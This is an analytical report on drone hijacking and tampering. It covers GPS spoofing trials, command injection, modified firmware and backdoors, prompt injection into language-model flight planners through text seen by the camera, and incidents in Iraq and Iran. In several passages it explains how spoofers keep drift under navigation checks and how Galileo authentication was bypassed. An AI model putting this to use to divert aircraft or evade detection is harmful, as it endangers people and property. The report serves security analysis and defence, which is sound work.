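# Can an intruder change a drone's goal in mid-mission? Takeover, tampering and the security of drone command

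## What is a drone's goal, and what would count as overwriting it?

A drone is an aircraft that flies with nobody on board. It receives orders over a radio, satellite or cable connection, or stores them in memory, and an onboard computer uses sensor measurements to work out how to follow them. An outsider can tamper with the orders, the measurements or the software during a flight. Tampering becomes a takeover, which much of the literature calls hijacking, if it lets the outsider decide where the drone goes or what it does.

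A police drone on its way to a car park might come down in a field instead, and several different causes would look the same from the ground. Somebody may have sent the drone counterfeit satellite-navigation signals, so that its computer calculated a position over the car park while it was over the field. Somebody may have radioed it a new destination in the operator's name. The last software update may have introduced a hidden change. If a language model plans the flight, the model may have treated the words on a banner as an instruction. There may also have been no attack, and the drone may have lost its radio connection and flown to an emergency landing spot that its owner had programmed.

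The drone was steering for the car park throughout the attack with counterfeit signals, but the forged order made it steer for the field. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because a second, independent position sensor would expose only the counterfeit signals, and checking the sender of each order would stop only the forged order. "Goal" therefore needs a meaning that does not depend on where the drone ends up. A drone's goal is the end state or task that its control system is working towards, wherever in the system that goal is located. The term does not imply that the drone wants anything.

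### From the operator to the motors

Operators plan missions and send orders from a ground station, which is a computer with a radio. The command link carries orders to the drone and reports back to the station. On small drones the reports and the video often share the same radio bands, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026), and many consumer models send the video without encryption.

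Encryption scrambles a message so that only holders of a key can read it. Authentication proves that a message came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody altered it on the way. People often confuse the two, but protection against forged orders depends on authentication. If a drone accepts a stranger's "fly to B" as the operator's order, the stranger controls the aircraft. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the inner workings of ArduPilot, open-source flight software that runs on more than a million vehicles. The paper points out that the messaging protocol ArduPilot uses has neither encryption nor authentication by default. A newer version of the protocol can sign messages to authenticate them, but users often leave signing off.

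Outsiders can attack a drone's radio signals without a key. Jamming covers a signal with noise so the receiver cannot use it. Spoofing sends a counterfeit signal that the receiver accepts as real. Both work on the command link and on satellite navigation, which is positioning from GPS and similar signals. GPS satellites broadcast an encrypted signal for military users and a separate civil signal. *Tractor Beam* (Noh, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) explains that the civil signal has neither encryption nor authentication.

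The autopilot is the onboard computer and software that turn a mission plan into motor commands. The mission plan is the stored list of waypoints, targets and limits that the operator gives the drone. Components vary with the maker and the purpose, but *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) finds the same basic parts in nearly all drones: a processor with its layers of software, sensors such as cameras, motors and other actuators, and a communication module.

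To follow a plan the autopilot needs to know where the drone is, and no sensor gives it that directly. It keeps a state estimate, a running calculation of position, speed and attitude (the way the aircraft is tilted and pointing). Konapalli and colleagues describe ArduPilot's version as a cycle of two steps. The software first predicts the new state from the motion sensors. Then it takes a fresh measurement, from satellite navigation, the barometer or the compass, and corrects the prediction:

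new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − predicted measurement)

K is a weight, larger when the sensor is considered more reliable than the software's prediction. A falsified measurement enters the system here and shifts the estimate by K times its error, and all later steps use the shifted estimate.

A chain of nested controllers lies downstream, each setting the target for the one inside it. The outermost compares the drone's estimated position with its target position and works out a speed. The next compares that speed with the estimated speed and works out an acceleration. Later steps turn the acceleration into an angle of lean, then a rate of rotation, then power to each motor. In ArduPilot the position controller runs about 50 times a second, the speed controller about 100 times and the innermost ones about 400 times. Only the outermost controller handles anything a person would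 recognise as a destination. The others handle speeds, angles and motor settings, which look the same whether the destination came from the operator or from an intruder.

The autopilot also contains fail-safe instructions from the start. A fail-safe is a behaviour, such as hovering, landing or returning to the starting point, that a drone switches to when something goes wrong. Some fail-safes respond to a lost command link or a bad position estimate, and others respond to faults in the computer itself. For example, ArduPilot cuts the motors to minimum thrust and disarms them if its main program loop has stalled for more than two seconds.

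### Where the goal sits in different drones

In a remotely piloted drone, most of the goal is in the pilot's head. *Controller Diagrams*, from the documentation for PX4, another open-source autopilot, shows that in some flight modes the software uses the position controller only to hold position or when the requested speed along an axis is zero, and otherwise bypasses it. So while the pilot is pushing the stick, the drone stores no destination. It stores only the pilot's latest request for a speed or a tilt, which the next request replaces a moment later. An intruder who captures the command link supplies the goal only for as long as the capture lasts. An intruder who falsifies the video picture deceives the pilot, while the drone still follows the pilot's commands.

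A drone that follows waypoints stores its destination on board, so it can keep flying when nobody can contact it. Noh and colleagues expect terrorists to fly on autopilot for this reason, since jamming the remote-control signal has no effect on a drone that isn't using it.

Drones that track something are a less clear case, because their destination is itself a measurement. Many consumer drones have a "follow me" mode, in which the drone reads the satellite position of its owner's phone and flies to it. Noh and colleagues recount a 2016 demonstration in which a researcher named Luo moved such a drone by falsifying the phone's position. The drone's own position data were correct and its instruction, "follow the phone", was unchanged, but its destination had moved. A military drone that locks on to a vehicle in its camera picture works the same way. Its stored instruction is to keep closing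 on that vehicle, and each new frame supplies the coordinates. If the drone also selects its own targets, it stores something more abstract, either a description of what to look for or a recogniser trained to find it. An intruder can therefore change which vehicle the drone flies at without changing the stored description or recogniser.

The newest arrangement puts a planner in front of the autopilot. The planner, sometimes a language model or a vision-language model, turns a task into steps. *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects*, a 2025 study of developers' practice, divides the work into taking in information, planning the task, executing the control commands and feeding back the result. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that a language model given a description of the commands a drone understands can, without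 special training, turn "survey the perimeter at 20 m" into waypoint commands.

In *PEACE*, Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella (2026) built a system of this kind and ran it in simulation. The language model reads the request once and writes a complete plan. A request to take off to 5 metres and then move forward 3 metres becomes two stored commands, which an ordinary program hands to the autopilot in order. The system uses the model again only if a command fails. A separate layer with fixed rules checks every movement, adjusts any altitude outside the permitted range to fall within it, and refuses moves beyond a geofence, a virtual boundary around the take-off point. The goal of such a drone exists both as a sentence and as a plan, and the two can differ.

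### Target minus measurement

All these machines share one piece of arithmetic. Konapalli and colleagues write it as

error = target − measurement

where the measurement is in practice the state estimate. The controller computes a correction from the size of the error, from the error that has built up over time and from how fast the error is changing. Then it measures again. The drone comes to rest when the error is zero.

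A drone is ordered to hold at 0 m on a north–south line, with north as positive. It is at 0 m and its position reading is correct. An intruder then adds 10 m to every reading. The drone has not moved, but the error is now 0 − 10 = −10 m, so the controller sends it south. When its true position is −4 m, the reading is 6 m and the error is −6 m, so it keeps moving south. It settles at a true position of −10 m, where the reading is 0 m.

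Suppose instead that the reading stays true and the intruder moves the target to −10 m. The figures come out like this:

| | Reading raised by 10 m | Target moved to −10 m |
|---|---|---|
| Stored target | 0 m | −10 m |
| Error at true position 0 m | 0 − 10 = −10 m | −10 − 0 = −10 m |
| Error at true position −4 m | 0 − 6 = −6 m | −10 − (−4) = −6 m |
| True position where it settles | −10 m | −10 m |
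| Position it reports there | 0 m | −10 m |

The two errors are equal at every position, not only at the two in the table. If x is the true position, the false reading gives an error of 0 − (x + 10) and the moved target gives −10 − x, which are the same number. Adding an amount to the measurement has the same effect on the error as subtracting it from the target. An observer watching both flights with binoculars or radar could not tell them apart. The stored target differs, but someone has to look inside the machine to see it. The drone's reports also differ, but that doesn't help much, because under the false reading the operator's screen shows the drone exactly on station.

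The same calculation explains the drone over the field. *Drones in Distress* (Eldosouky, Ferdowsi and Saad, 2019) applies it to a drone flying straight to a destination under counterfeit satellite signals. The navigation software plots a route from the false position to the real destination, but the aircraft flies a parallel route that ends at the place the attacker chose. The stored destination never changes. Experiments support the direction of the effect. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) reports that when the researchers drew a hovering drone's calculated position away from its commanded one, the flight controller moved the aircraft the opposite way.

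Real autopilots are more complicated than the table. The state estimate blends several sensors, so it may follow a false reading slowly or only in part, and a sudden jump can set off a fail-safe. ArduPilot's controllers also have a term that depends only on the target, so moving the target could produce slightly different motion along the way from a false reading. The term for built-up error still brings the drone to rest in the same place in both cases, provided the software keeps accepting the false reading.

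### Four things an intruder can change

One is any data that feeds the state estimate or the drone's picture of its surroundings. Examples are counterfeit satellite signals and Luo's falsified phone.

An intruder may also target the orders, either by sending forged ones that the drone accepts as its operator's (command injection) or by getting into the ground station and sending orders that are genuine in every technical respect.

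The program is a third, and it includes the trained weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network responds to its input. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who take apart a manufacturer's official update, modify it and repackage it. If the owner installs the modified update, the attacker can have complete control of the drone. Someone in the supply chain can also modify the software before the drone reaches its owner. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in software or a trained model that appears only when a trigger is present, so a drone with a backdoor may pass every check until it meets the trigger.

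The last is the planner's interpretation of its instructions. Prompt injection is text or speech in a model's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. Like false data, it can arrive through the camera, but it can do harm even when the data is accurate. A drone can read a sentence on a wall correctly and still be misdirected if the model follows it. This can happen because a language model receives its task and its description of the scene in much the same form, whereas a position reading, true or false, can only be a position. In the system that Uysal and colleagues built, the operator's task, the drone's state and the list of objects in view go to the model together in one message. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) singles out this step from perception to reasoning as something designers need to secure.

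*α³-SecBench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) instead sorts 175 kinds of threat to drones run by language models into seven layers: sensors, perception, planning, control, network, remote computing and the language model itself. This helps identify which part to repair, but not whether the drone's goal changed. The benchmark could not easily show that either, because it delivers every attack to the model under test as an altered observation, whichever layer the attack belongs to.

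Konapalli and colleagues list four routes into ArduPilot: injected commands, changed settings, manipulated sensors, and abuse of the rules for handling faults. Changed settings are hard to classify. An intruder might raise the threshold at which the autopilot rejects a suspicious reading. The change can arrive over the command link, like an order, but it alters how the program behaves, and its only purpose may be to let false data through later. Similarly, an altered home position doesn't affect the flight until a fail-safe sends the drone "home". Real attacks will often combine two of the four routes.

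### What remains when the interference stops

This report uses its own test for whether an intruder has changed a drone's goal, because knowing what the intruder tampered with does not settle the question. The test is what the drone does once the interference stops and true data return. If it resumes its old task, the interference only misled it about the world. If it keeps to the new task, somebody has overwritten its goal.

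In the 10 m example, the drone flies back to 0 m once the false reading is removed. If an intruder moved the target instead, the drone stays at −10 m even after the intruder is gone, until somebody sends it a correct order.

Tests on actual drones add a third answer. Noh and colleagues interrupted the satellite reception of four consumer models during preset flights, and all four stopped and hovered. Once their receivers locked on to a signal again (a counterfeit one in these trials), the models behaved differently. The Parrot Bebop 2 resumed its flight plan where it had left off. The DJI Phantom 3 Standard and Phantom 4 kept hovering, now using satellite navigation. The 3DR Solo stayed in its fail-safe mode and would have waited for a new command from its pilot.

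The Phantoms and the Solo were following a rule that the manufacturer had built in. They did not resume the old task, but they did not take on an intruder's task either. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) explicitly defines recovery in this way: once the software detects an attack, it hands over to a second controller that changes the mission's objective and carries out a safety manoeuvre. A fail-safe is thus an authorised change of goal. An intruder can trigger it with noise alone but cannot choose what the drone then does, though an intruder who knows the response in advance may still find it useful.

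A drone that survives an attack but then flies outside the limits in its plan has resumed only part of its task. In an experiment in *SpecGuard* (2024), a drone had instructions to stay inside a geofence, keep within a 10 m operating boundary and fly above 25 m. Existing recovery methods keep a drone from crashing, but under spoofing one of them steered this drone across both the boundary and the geofence.

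With a backdoor, the interference is the altered program, and it lasts until the owner replaces that program. The drone may return to its old task when the trigger disappears, which looks like a pass, but the hidden behaviour remains and the next trigger can set it off. For language-model planners, the result depends on the design. If the model writes the whole plan at once, an injected sentence that got into the plan would stay in force after the drone had flown past the sign. This is an inference from the design, since the trials that Uysal and colleagues ran included no such attack. If the model makes a new plan at every step, the effect might fade once the words were out of view, or it might persist because the model keeps a record of what it has seen.

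Some drones have no plan to inspect. In an end-to-end learned policy, a neural network maps camera images and other readings directly to control commands, and whatever goal it has is spread through its weights. Uysal and colleagues object to such policies because nobody can audit their decisions. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) examines an attack that adds a constant false offset to a learned policy's position data, which requires no access to the network. Does the test still work when there is no stored target to look up?

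The test still works here because it relies on behaviour. The offset doesn't change the network's weights, so once true data return, the network responds to a given situation just as it did before. By this test, the attack misled the policy but didn't change its goal. This conclusion is less certain for a network with a memory, which could retain traces of the false data, and an investigator would want to see several flights before trusting it. Unlike with a waypoint drone, the test can show that the policy's goal is the same as before the attack but not what that goal is, and training may have produced a goal the owner didn't intend.

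False position data might put a drone over the wrong building, where it drops its bomb. A minute later the true signal returns, and the drone resumes its mission plan and flies home. By the test, its goal was intact throughout, but most people will find that conclusion absurd because the drone bombed the wrong building.

The verdict is correct about the kind of tampering, but it does not measure the harm. When an act cannot be undone, the test is whether the drone would have held its fire if true data had returned a second earlier. If so, the intruder tampered with its data, and the missing defence was a position check before release. If the drone would have bombed that building anyway, the intruder had changed its orders or its program, and a perfect position fix would only have made the strike more accurate. A one-way attack drone, which is its own warhead, leaves even less evidence because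 it is destroyed on impact and cannot be observed resuming its mission. Investigators would then have to rely on records sent before the strike, such as the drone's reports over the command link, and those may repeat the false position.

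## Can false navigation signals divert a drone without changing its goal?

False navigation signals can divert a drone without changing its goal. The 10 m example in the previous section showed the principle, and researchers have used such signals to move real aircraft since 2012. Published tests differ on how much control this gives an attacker. Making a drone crash is fairly easy and pushing it in a rough direction is feasible, but none of the outdoor tests below brought a drone down at a chosen spot.

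### Why a receiver accepts a counterfeit

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position by timing signals from satellites. Each satellite broadcasts its own repeating code, with data that lets the receiver work out where the satellite was and when the signal left it. The delay gives the distance to that satellite, and distances to four satellites are enough to fix a position. Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues point out in *GNSS-WASP* (2025) that the method of generating the civil codes is public. Anybody with suitable equipment can therefore produce signals of the right form and set their delays to control the position that the receiver computes. The real signals are faint by the time they reach the ground, so a transmitter on a nearby hill can easily overpower them.

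An outsider without the key cannot generate the next part of the encrypted military signal, and Shepard and colleagues consider the signal extremely hard to counterfeit. But if someone jams it and the drone's software switches to the civil signal, the drone becomes as exposed as a consumer model. Some experts have tried to explain Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 in 2011 this way.

A false signal can take over a receiver abruptly or smoothly. In the abrupt method, which Noh and colleagues call hard spoofing, the false signal is not aligned with the true one, so at first it acts like jamming. The receiver loses the satellites, searches again and locks on to the strongest signal it finds. This takes tens of seconds, and the drone's software can treat the gap as a warning. In soft spoofing, the false signal starts out aligned with the true one and too weak to affect the receiver. It grows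 until it is slightly stronger than the true signal, then gradually shifts away from it, and the receiver follows. The receiver never loses its lock, so there is no gap for the software to detect.

*Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) defines a drone as captured once the spoofer "gains the ability to eventually specify the UAV's position and velocity estimates". The word "eventually" allows for the drone's other sensors, which can make the estimates lag behind the false signal. The definition covers only these estimates, so a captured drone's mission plan can be unchanged, and normally is.

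The same paper calls spoofing covert if the spoofer tries to evade detection and overt if not. An overt spoofer can use a very strong signal and sudden jumps in the false readings, while a covert one has to keep every reading within the range that the drone's checks tolerate. Staying within that range limits how fast the error can grow, but over time the drone may still end up far from its flight plan without raising an alarm.

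### White Sands, 2012

On 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, Shepard and colleagues tried soft spoofing on a flying drone at White Sands Missile Range. The trade magazine Inside GNSS called the work the first demonstration that an outsider could commandeer a civilian drone in mid-flight with false GPS signals. The drone, a Hornet Mini of a kind that police forces use, was about five feet long and weighed about ten pounds. The university team owned it and had not altered it.

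The ground controller ordered the drone to hover at about 60 feet, where it held its position automatically. From a hilltop about 620 m away, the transmitter sent false signals that captured the drone's receiver at once. Its operator then used the signals to give the receiver a false velocity, and the drone moved in the opposite direction.

The vertical trials are the most instructive because they show that a working altimeter did not protect the drone when its software also used false GPS data. The Hornet Mini took its height from the altimeter and ignored GPS height, but its software used GPS vertical speed to predict the next height before correcting that prediction with the altimeter reading. A false signal of a steady climb therefore raised the height estimate, and the autopilot flew the aircraft down. This happened in the last three demonstrations, although the spoofer had not interfered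 with the altimeter.

A safety pilot stood by to stop the drone from drifting out of control, which could happen because the drone's movement did not change the false position. In the 10 m example of the previous section, the false reading was wrong by a fixed amount but still changed as the drone moved, so the drone settled at a new place. A single transmitter does not produce that kind of error by itself, because it broadcasts whatever position its operator has selected. If the false position stays 10 m too far north, the drone flies south, the reading is still 10 m too far north, and the drone keeps flying south.

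To prevent this, the spoofer's operator has to keep adjusting the false signals by hand as the drone responds. The operator needs to know the drone's true position in real time to within metres, have a model of how the autopilot reacts, and estimate the path it is trying to follow. Causing a crash requires none of this, which is why Shepard and colleagues found it easy to crash a drone and hard to steer one finely. They claimed short-term control in three dimensions and concluded that hijacking was possible. Their results support that conclusion, provided "hijacking" means roughly controlling an aircraft's movement for a short time with someone ready to rescue it.

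### Tractor Beam, 2019

Noh and colleagues, at the Korean university KAIST, wanted to drive intruding drones away from the places they threaten, such as airports and barracks. Jamming makes a drone hover over the site, and a laser makes it crash there, so they needed to control its direction instead.

They had to deal with fail-safes, which earlier work had mostly left out. They criticise the method of Kerns and colleagues for this omission, and because the drone's direction kept changing in simulation, which is dangerous in an aircraft that may be carrying explosives. To handle fail-safes, they sorted drones by their response when a lost signal returns, as described in the previous section, and found a method for each type.

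To move a hovering DJI Phantom west, the spoofer gradually shifts its false position east, and the drone corrects as it would for wind. When the Parrot Bebop 2 resumes its flight plan, it plots a new line from its false position to the next waypoint. It then flies parallel to that line from its real position, so the spoofer can send it in almost any direction by choosing a suitable false position.

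The 3DR Solo was harder to divert. Its software compares the velocity from the satellite receiver with the velocity from its motion sensors ten times a second. If the two disagree for about a second, the drone enters a fail-safe mode that doesn't use satellite navigation, so false signals no longer affect it. To avoid triggering the fail-safe, a spoofer must use soft spoofing and a false position that moves roughly as the drone does. The scheme also covers drones that land when they lose the signal, but the researchers found no consumer model that does so.

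The last column below is calculated from the published angles. It shows how far to the side of its intended path the drone would be if it flew 500 m with the largest error and nobody corrected it.

| Drone | How tested | Largest direction error | Sideways miss after 500 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Phantom 3 Standard | 10 real flights | under 20° | up to 171 m |
| DJI Phantom 4 | 10 real flights | under 3° | up to 26 m |
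| Parrot Bebop 2 | 10 real flights | 10° | up to 87 m |
| 3DR Solo | simulation, 15 false starting positions | under 9° | up to 78 m |

With errors of this size, a spoofer could move a drone away from a runway but could not, without correction, bring it down in a particular courtyard. The researchers say a spoofer could correct the direction during the flight, but that again requires watching the real drone. In the Bebop trials they also knew the drone's destination in advance, and they accept that estimating it would make the direction less accurate. The Solo result is weaker evidence than the others because it came from altering the output of a simulated receiver, which left out the most difficult step, a seamless takeover by radio.

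Where a spoofer can steer a drone also depends on its path-following software. When the team put two other common path-following methods into the Solo's simulated software, the drone would move in only three directions, along its track or at right angles to it on either side. A spoofer could still move it about by making it zigzag.

A later laboratory study supports the White Sands team's caution. In *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* (2022), Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues broadcast false signals to DJI and Autel drones inside a controlled chamber. The drones were still vulnerable, but controlling their movements completely required carefully adjusting the signals in real time.

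### What newer tests add

The drones in those trials are now old models, and more recent work has focused less on steering a single aircraft and more on getting past the checks meant to stop such attacks.

*GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) tested the autopilot PX4 in a flight simulator. PX4 compares each satellite reading with its own prediction, divides the difference by the largest it will accept, and rejects the reading if the result is above 1. The researchers moved the false position by 0.0003 in latitude every three seconds, and the ratio stayed below 1 while PX4's position estimate followed the false signal. If the figure is in degrees, as it appears to be, that is about 33 m every three seconds, or 11 m/s. The simulation fed false coordinates directly into the software, so it tested the autopilot's tolerance but not whether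 a real receiver would have followed the false signal.

Tibaldo and colleagues tested their method on real receivers, but not on a flying drone. The method uses at least four synchronised transmitters above the target area, each roughly in line with the satellite it imitates. Every receiver in the area then computes a displaced position that still changes correctly as the receiver moves. The measured distance between two receivers about 10 m apart stayed the same to within 0.97 m on average, at false locations 1,000 m from the reference point. In simulation, the method displaced a square formation of four receivers within an area of one square kilometre without being detected.

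This partly removes the obstacle that made a safety pilot necessary in 2012. The false reading now responds to the drone's motion, much as in the 10 m example, so the autopilot's feedback loop would keep working and nobody would need to track each aircraft to the metre. The method could divert a whole swarm in formation. But it is far harder than using one transmitter on a hill, because the attacker has to keep several transmitters in the right places in the air, with clocks that agree to within nanoseconds. An army might manage this, but a lone criminal probably could not.

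Drones have not become much harder to spoof since then. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) reports that most small drones use GPS as their only navigation source for following waypoints, staying inside geofences and returning home. Its topics for future research include a spoofing detector that combines satellite and inertial data and suits low-cost autopilots.

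### Comparing the signal with the drone's own motion

A month after White Sands, Humphreys (*Taking It to the House*, 2012) told a subcommittee of the US Congress that civil spoofing had no quick, easy and cheap fix and that even the most effective defences were not foolproof. He added that reasonable, affordable defences would make an attack much harder, and all of this is still true.

The cheapest defence uses parts that nearly every drone already carries. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure the aircraft's motion without any radio signal, so software can calculate a speed from them and compare it with the speed from satellite navigation. The check has to tolerate some mismatch, and a patient spoofer can stay inside it. Suppose the software raises an alarm only when the two speeds differ by more than 0.3 m/s. A false signal that drifts at exactly 0.3 m/s for five minutes stays within the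 limit:

0.3 m/s × 300 s = 90 m

A delivery drone 90 m off course may be over the wrong street. The 0.3 m/s figure is only an illustration, and the PX4 simulation suggests that some real checks are much looser.

It may seem odd that the software does not notice when the total error reaches 90 m. It has nothing to compare the total with. Each accepted reading pulls the state estimate towards the false position, and the next prediction starts from there. The update rule from the previous section shows the effect. Take one reading a second, a weight K of 0.5 and no noise, and let the false position move 0.3 m further from the truth every second:

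| Time | Total error in the false signal | Reading minus prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.3 m | 0.30 m |
| 2 s | 0.6 m | 0.45 m |
| 10 s | 3 m | 0.60 m |
| 60 s | 18 m | 0.60 m |
| 300 s | 90 m | 0.60 m |

The disagreement levels off at 0.3 ÷ K, or 0.6 m, however long the attack lasts, so an alarm set at 1 m would never sound.

A tighter limit would help, but it would also cause more false alarms, because inertial sensors drift even without an attack. An accelerometer with a constant error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, produces a speed error of 0.3 m/s after 30 seconds. Uncorrected, the position error after five minutes would be ½ × 0.01 × 300² = 450 m, five times the error caused by the attack. Autopilots use satellite navigation to remove this drift, so the check compares satellite data with a less stable source. Reflections from tall buildings add more false alarms.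 Noh and colleagues argue that operators who need their drones to finish a mission will accept a loose limit for this reason.

Ships have the same weakness. Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, show that an attacker can disguise the deception as drift caused by slowly changing ocean currents. A navigator would expect some drift and correct for it, steering the ship off course as the attacker intends.

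Two refinements make the attacker's work harder. The drone can add up the mismatches between its satellite and inertial readings over time, since random noise tends to cancel out and a steady push in one direction does not. It can also make a sudden, unpredictable manoeuvre. A spoofer who has to track the drone cannot adjust the false signal quickly enough, so the satellite and inertial speeds briefly disagree. Tibaldo and colleagues designed their spoofing method to defeat this manoeuvre by producing false positions that automatically follow the receiver's movements. They found that accumulated error statistics could still expose the spoofing, particularly with widely spaced receivers, but detection was slower and required more equipment.

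### Antennas that sense direction

Real satellite signals arrive from all over the sky, whereas those from a single transmitter on a hill all come from one direction. A receiver with several antennas can measure this difference. The test is strong because a spoofer cannot change the direction its signals come from by adjusting their content.

The antennas need enough space between them, and Noh and colleagues regard most consumer drones, which measure less than a metre from motor to motor, as too small. In 2012, Shepard and colleagues described a single-antenna method in development, but they expected receivers with it to cost several times as much. This defence suits large military drones better because they have more space and bigger budgets. Even on those drones, transmitters placed in line with the satellites would defeat a simple test of direction.

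A signal-strength meter is much cheaper and catches the crudest attacks, in which the false signal is far stronger than any satellite's. It will usually miss a false signal that is only slightly stronger than the real one.

Using a second satellite system also gives some protection. The Phantom 4 received Russian GLONASS signals as well as GPS, and a false GPS signal alone did not capture it in the KAIST trials. The drone locked on to the false signal only when the researchers interfered with GLONASS at the same time.

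### Signals that prove where they came from

Authentication addresses the problem at its source, and it has advanced since 2012. Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, now attaches proof of origin to its free public signal through a service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Each satellite sends a short tag calculated from its navigation data with a secret key, and reveals the key only later. The receiver stores the data and the tag, then uses the key to check that they match. A forger cannot produce a valid tag in time, because the key is still secret when the tag is due. Electronic Cats' *RFSAM-GNSS-AT-01*, a test procedure from a maker of security-testing hardware, gives 24 July 2025 as the start of the operational service.

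According to the procedure, a satellite's authentication tag protects a drone only if the drone's receiver checks it, so the owner has to confirm that it does. The older civil GPS signal, which many drones use, still has no such tag. In 2012, Humphreys asked for funding to add an authentication signature to a civil GPS signal.

A receiver that checks every tag can still be spoofed. The tag proves that the navigation data are genuine, but the receiver calculates its position from when the signals arrive. If an attacker delays genuine signals by different amounts, the data pass the check but the position is wrong. Tibaldo and colleagues cite work by Motallebighomi and others that got past Galileo's authentication in this way. Shepard and colleagues had preferred to put the unpredictable signature in the ranging code, the part of the signal that the receiver times. That would make a delayed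 or substituted signal harder to pass off as real, though they did not claim it would be foolproof.

How often a receiver can check that signals are genuine also matters. The 2012 proposals for GPS would have left five minutes between checks of each satellite's signal, long enough for the slow drift described above to reach 90 m.

### Cameras and maps

A downward-facing camera can help in two ways. The simpler is to track patches of ground from frame to frame and calculate how fast the drone is moving over them. This needs no map, but small errors accumulate, so the position becomes uncertain again after a long flight. The other is to match the view with stored aerial pictures, which gives an actual position and can expose a drift that has built up over five minutes.

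Neither method needs a satellite signal, but both need distinctive visual features, which may not be visible over open water or fresh snow, or in fog or darkness. Maps also go out of date, especially in a war, when the buildings that the software uses as landmarks may have been destroyed.

An onboard camera doesn't protect a drone from false satellite signals if the software stops relying on it at the wrong moment. In trials by Noh and colleagues, a Phantom 4 that lost its satellite signal switched to its optical sensors and hovered, as intended. Once it locked on to the false signal, it switched back to satellite navigation and the researchers could steer it. It flew straighter than the Phantom 3, and they suspected that its camera and ultrasonic sensors had made it more stable, so the additional sensors may have made the hijack more accurate. For the camera to work as a defence, the software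 has to check a returning satellite signal against the camera's estimate and have a rule for what to do when they disagree.

Noh and colleagues also propose that a traffic-management service compare each drone's flight with its registered route. The service would need its own measurement of the drone's position, from radar for instance. It could not rely on the identity broadcasts that small drones must make in the United States, because the position in them comes from the drone, and a spoofed drone would broadcast a false position.

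### When the false signal ends

The spoofer does not change the mission plan, so in principle a drone could resume its task as soon as the true signal returns. Whether it does depends on what its software did during the spoofing.

In the KAIST trials, the abrupt loss of signal suspended the automatic flight, and only the Bebop resumed it without being prompted. Parrot's software handles lost reception as a temporary problem, like the kind caused by flying between tall buildings. Resuming automatically is convenient after an innocent fault, but it also let the researchers steer the drone with a false position. The Solo waits for its pilot, which is more cautious because the returning signal may be false.

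Soft spoofing does not suspend the flight plan. If the drone accepts the true signal afterwards, the Bebop would draw a new line to its next waypoint from wherever it had ended up, and the Solo would head back towards its original track. The way the checks work suggests that a drone may not accept the signal, though these trials did not test this. After a long, gentle deception, the state estimate may be 90 m out. If the true signal then returns suddenly, it disagrees with the estimate by 90 m, and a check for sudden disagreement cannot identify the new reading as the correct one. The drone may reject the reading, or enter a fail-safe and abandon its mission, even if, like the Solo, it had pursued its original goal throughout the attack.

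False data can also have a lasting effect if the software stores them as a target. Suppose a drone reads a position 10 m too far north and stores that reading as the point where it should hover. When the true signal returns, the stored point lies 10 m north of the drone, and the drone will fly there unless it has picked a new point in the meantime. A home position recorded under a false signal would likewise send the drone to the wrong place at its next fail-safe return. These are changed goals by the test of what a drone does once true data return, even though nobody forged an order. Defences that only restore the correct position would leave the wrong targets in memory, so after a suspected attack the operator also has to check every location the drone stored while the signal was false.

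## What has happened to drones in war?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which an enemy took command of an armed drone and used its weapon. The best-known wartime incidents involve false or missing navigation signals, or video that the enemy watched. These incidents are harder to judge than the trials in the previous section, because researchers at a test range know what they transmitted and can read the drone's records afterwards. In a war, the attacker knows what it transmitted while the drone's operator knows what the drone was supposed to do, and both may have reasons to keep quiet or exaggerate.

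### Drone video in Iraq, 2009

In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had recorded live video from American Predator drones. American troops had found recordings on a captured militant's laptop. The drones sent their video without encryption, so anyone with a suitable receiver could watch it. US officials acknowledged the weakness but said they had no evidence that militants had taken control of a drone or interfered with its flight.

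The militants used none of the four kinds of tampering. They watched the video signal without transmitting anything, so the drone's orders, measurements and software did not change. They could still spoil a mission. If they saw their own house in the video, they could leave it, and the drone would go on watching an empty building as its crew had ordered.

To command the drone, the militants would have had to transmit to it over the link and get it to accept their signal as an order from its crew. Encrypting the video would have kept them from watching it but would not have stopped forged orders.

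### The RQ-170 over Iran, 2011

On 4 December 2011, American operators lost control of an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance drone. Unnamed US officials said the CIA had been flying it on the Afghan side of the border with Iran. The Iranian government said its cyberwarfare unit had taken over the aircraft and landed it near Kashmar, about 225 km inside Iran, with little damage.

An Iranian engineer gave the Christian Science Monitor a more detailed account. He said Iran had jammed the drone's control signals from satellites and the ground, so the aircraft fell back on its autopilot and satellite navigation. Iran then sent false GPS signals, and the drone landed in Iran while its computer calculated that it was at its home base in Afghanistan.

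If he was right, Iran never sent the drone an order. The jamming would have triggered a fail-safe, an authorised change of goal from spying to going home. The false signals would then have corrupted the drone's position data, the first of the four kinds of tampering. The drone would still have been pursuing a goal its owner had given it when it landed.

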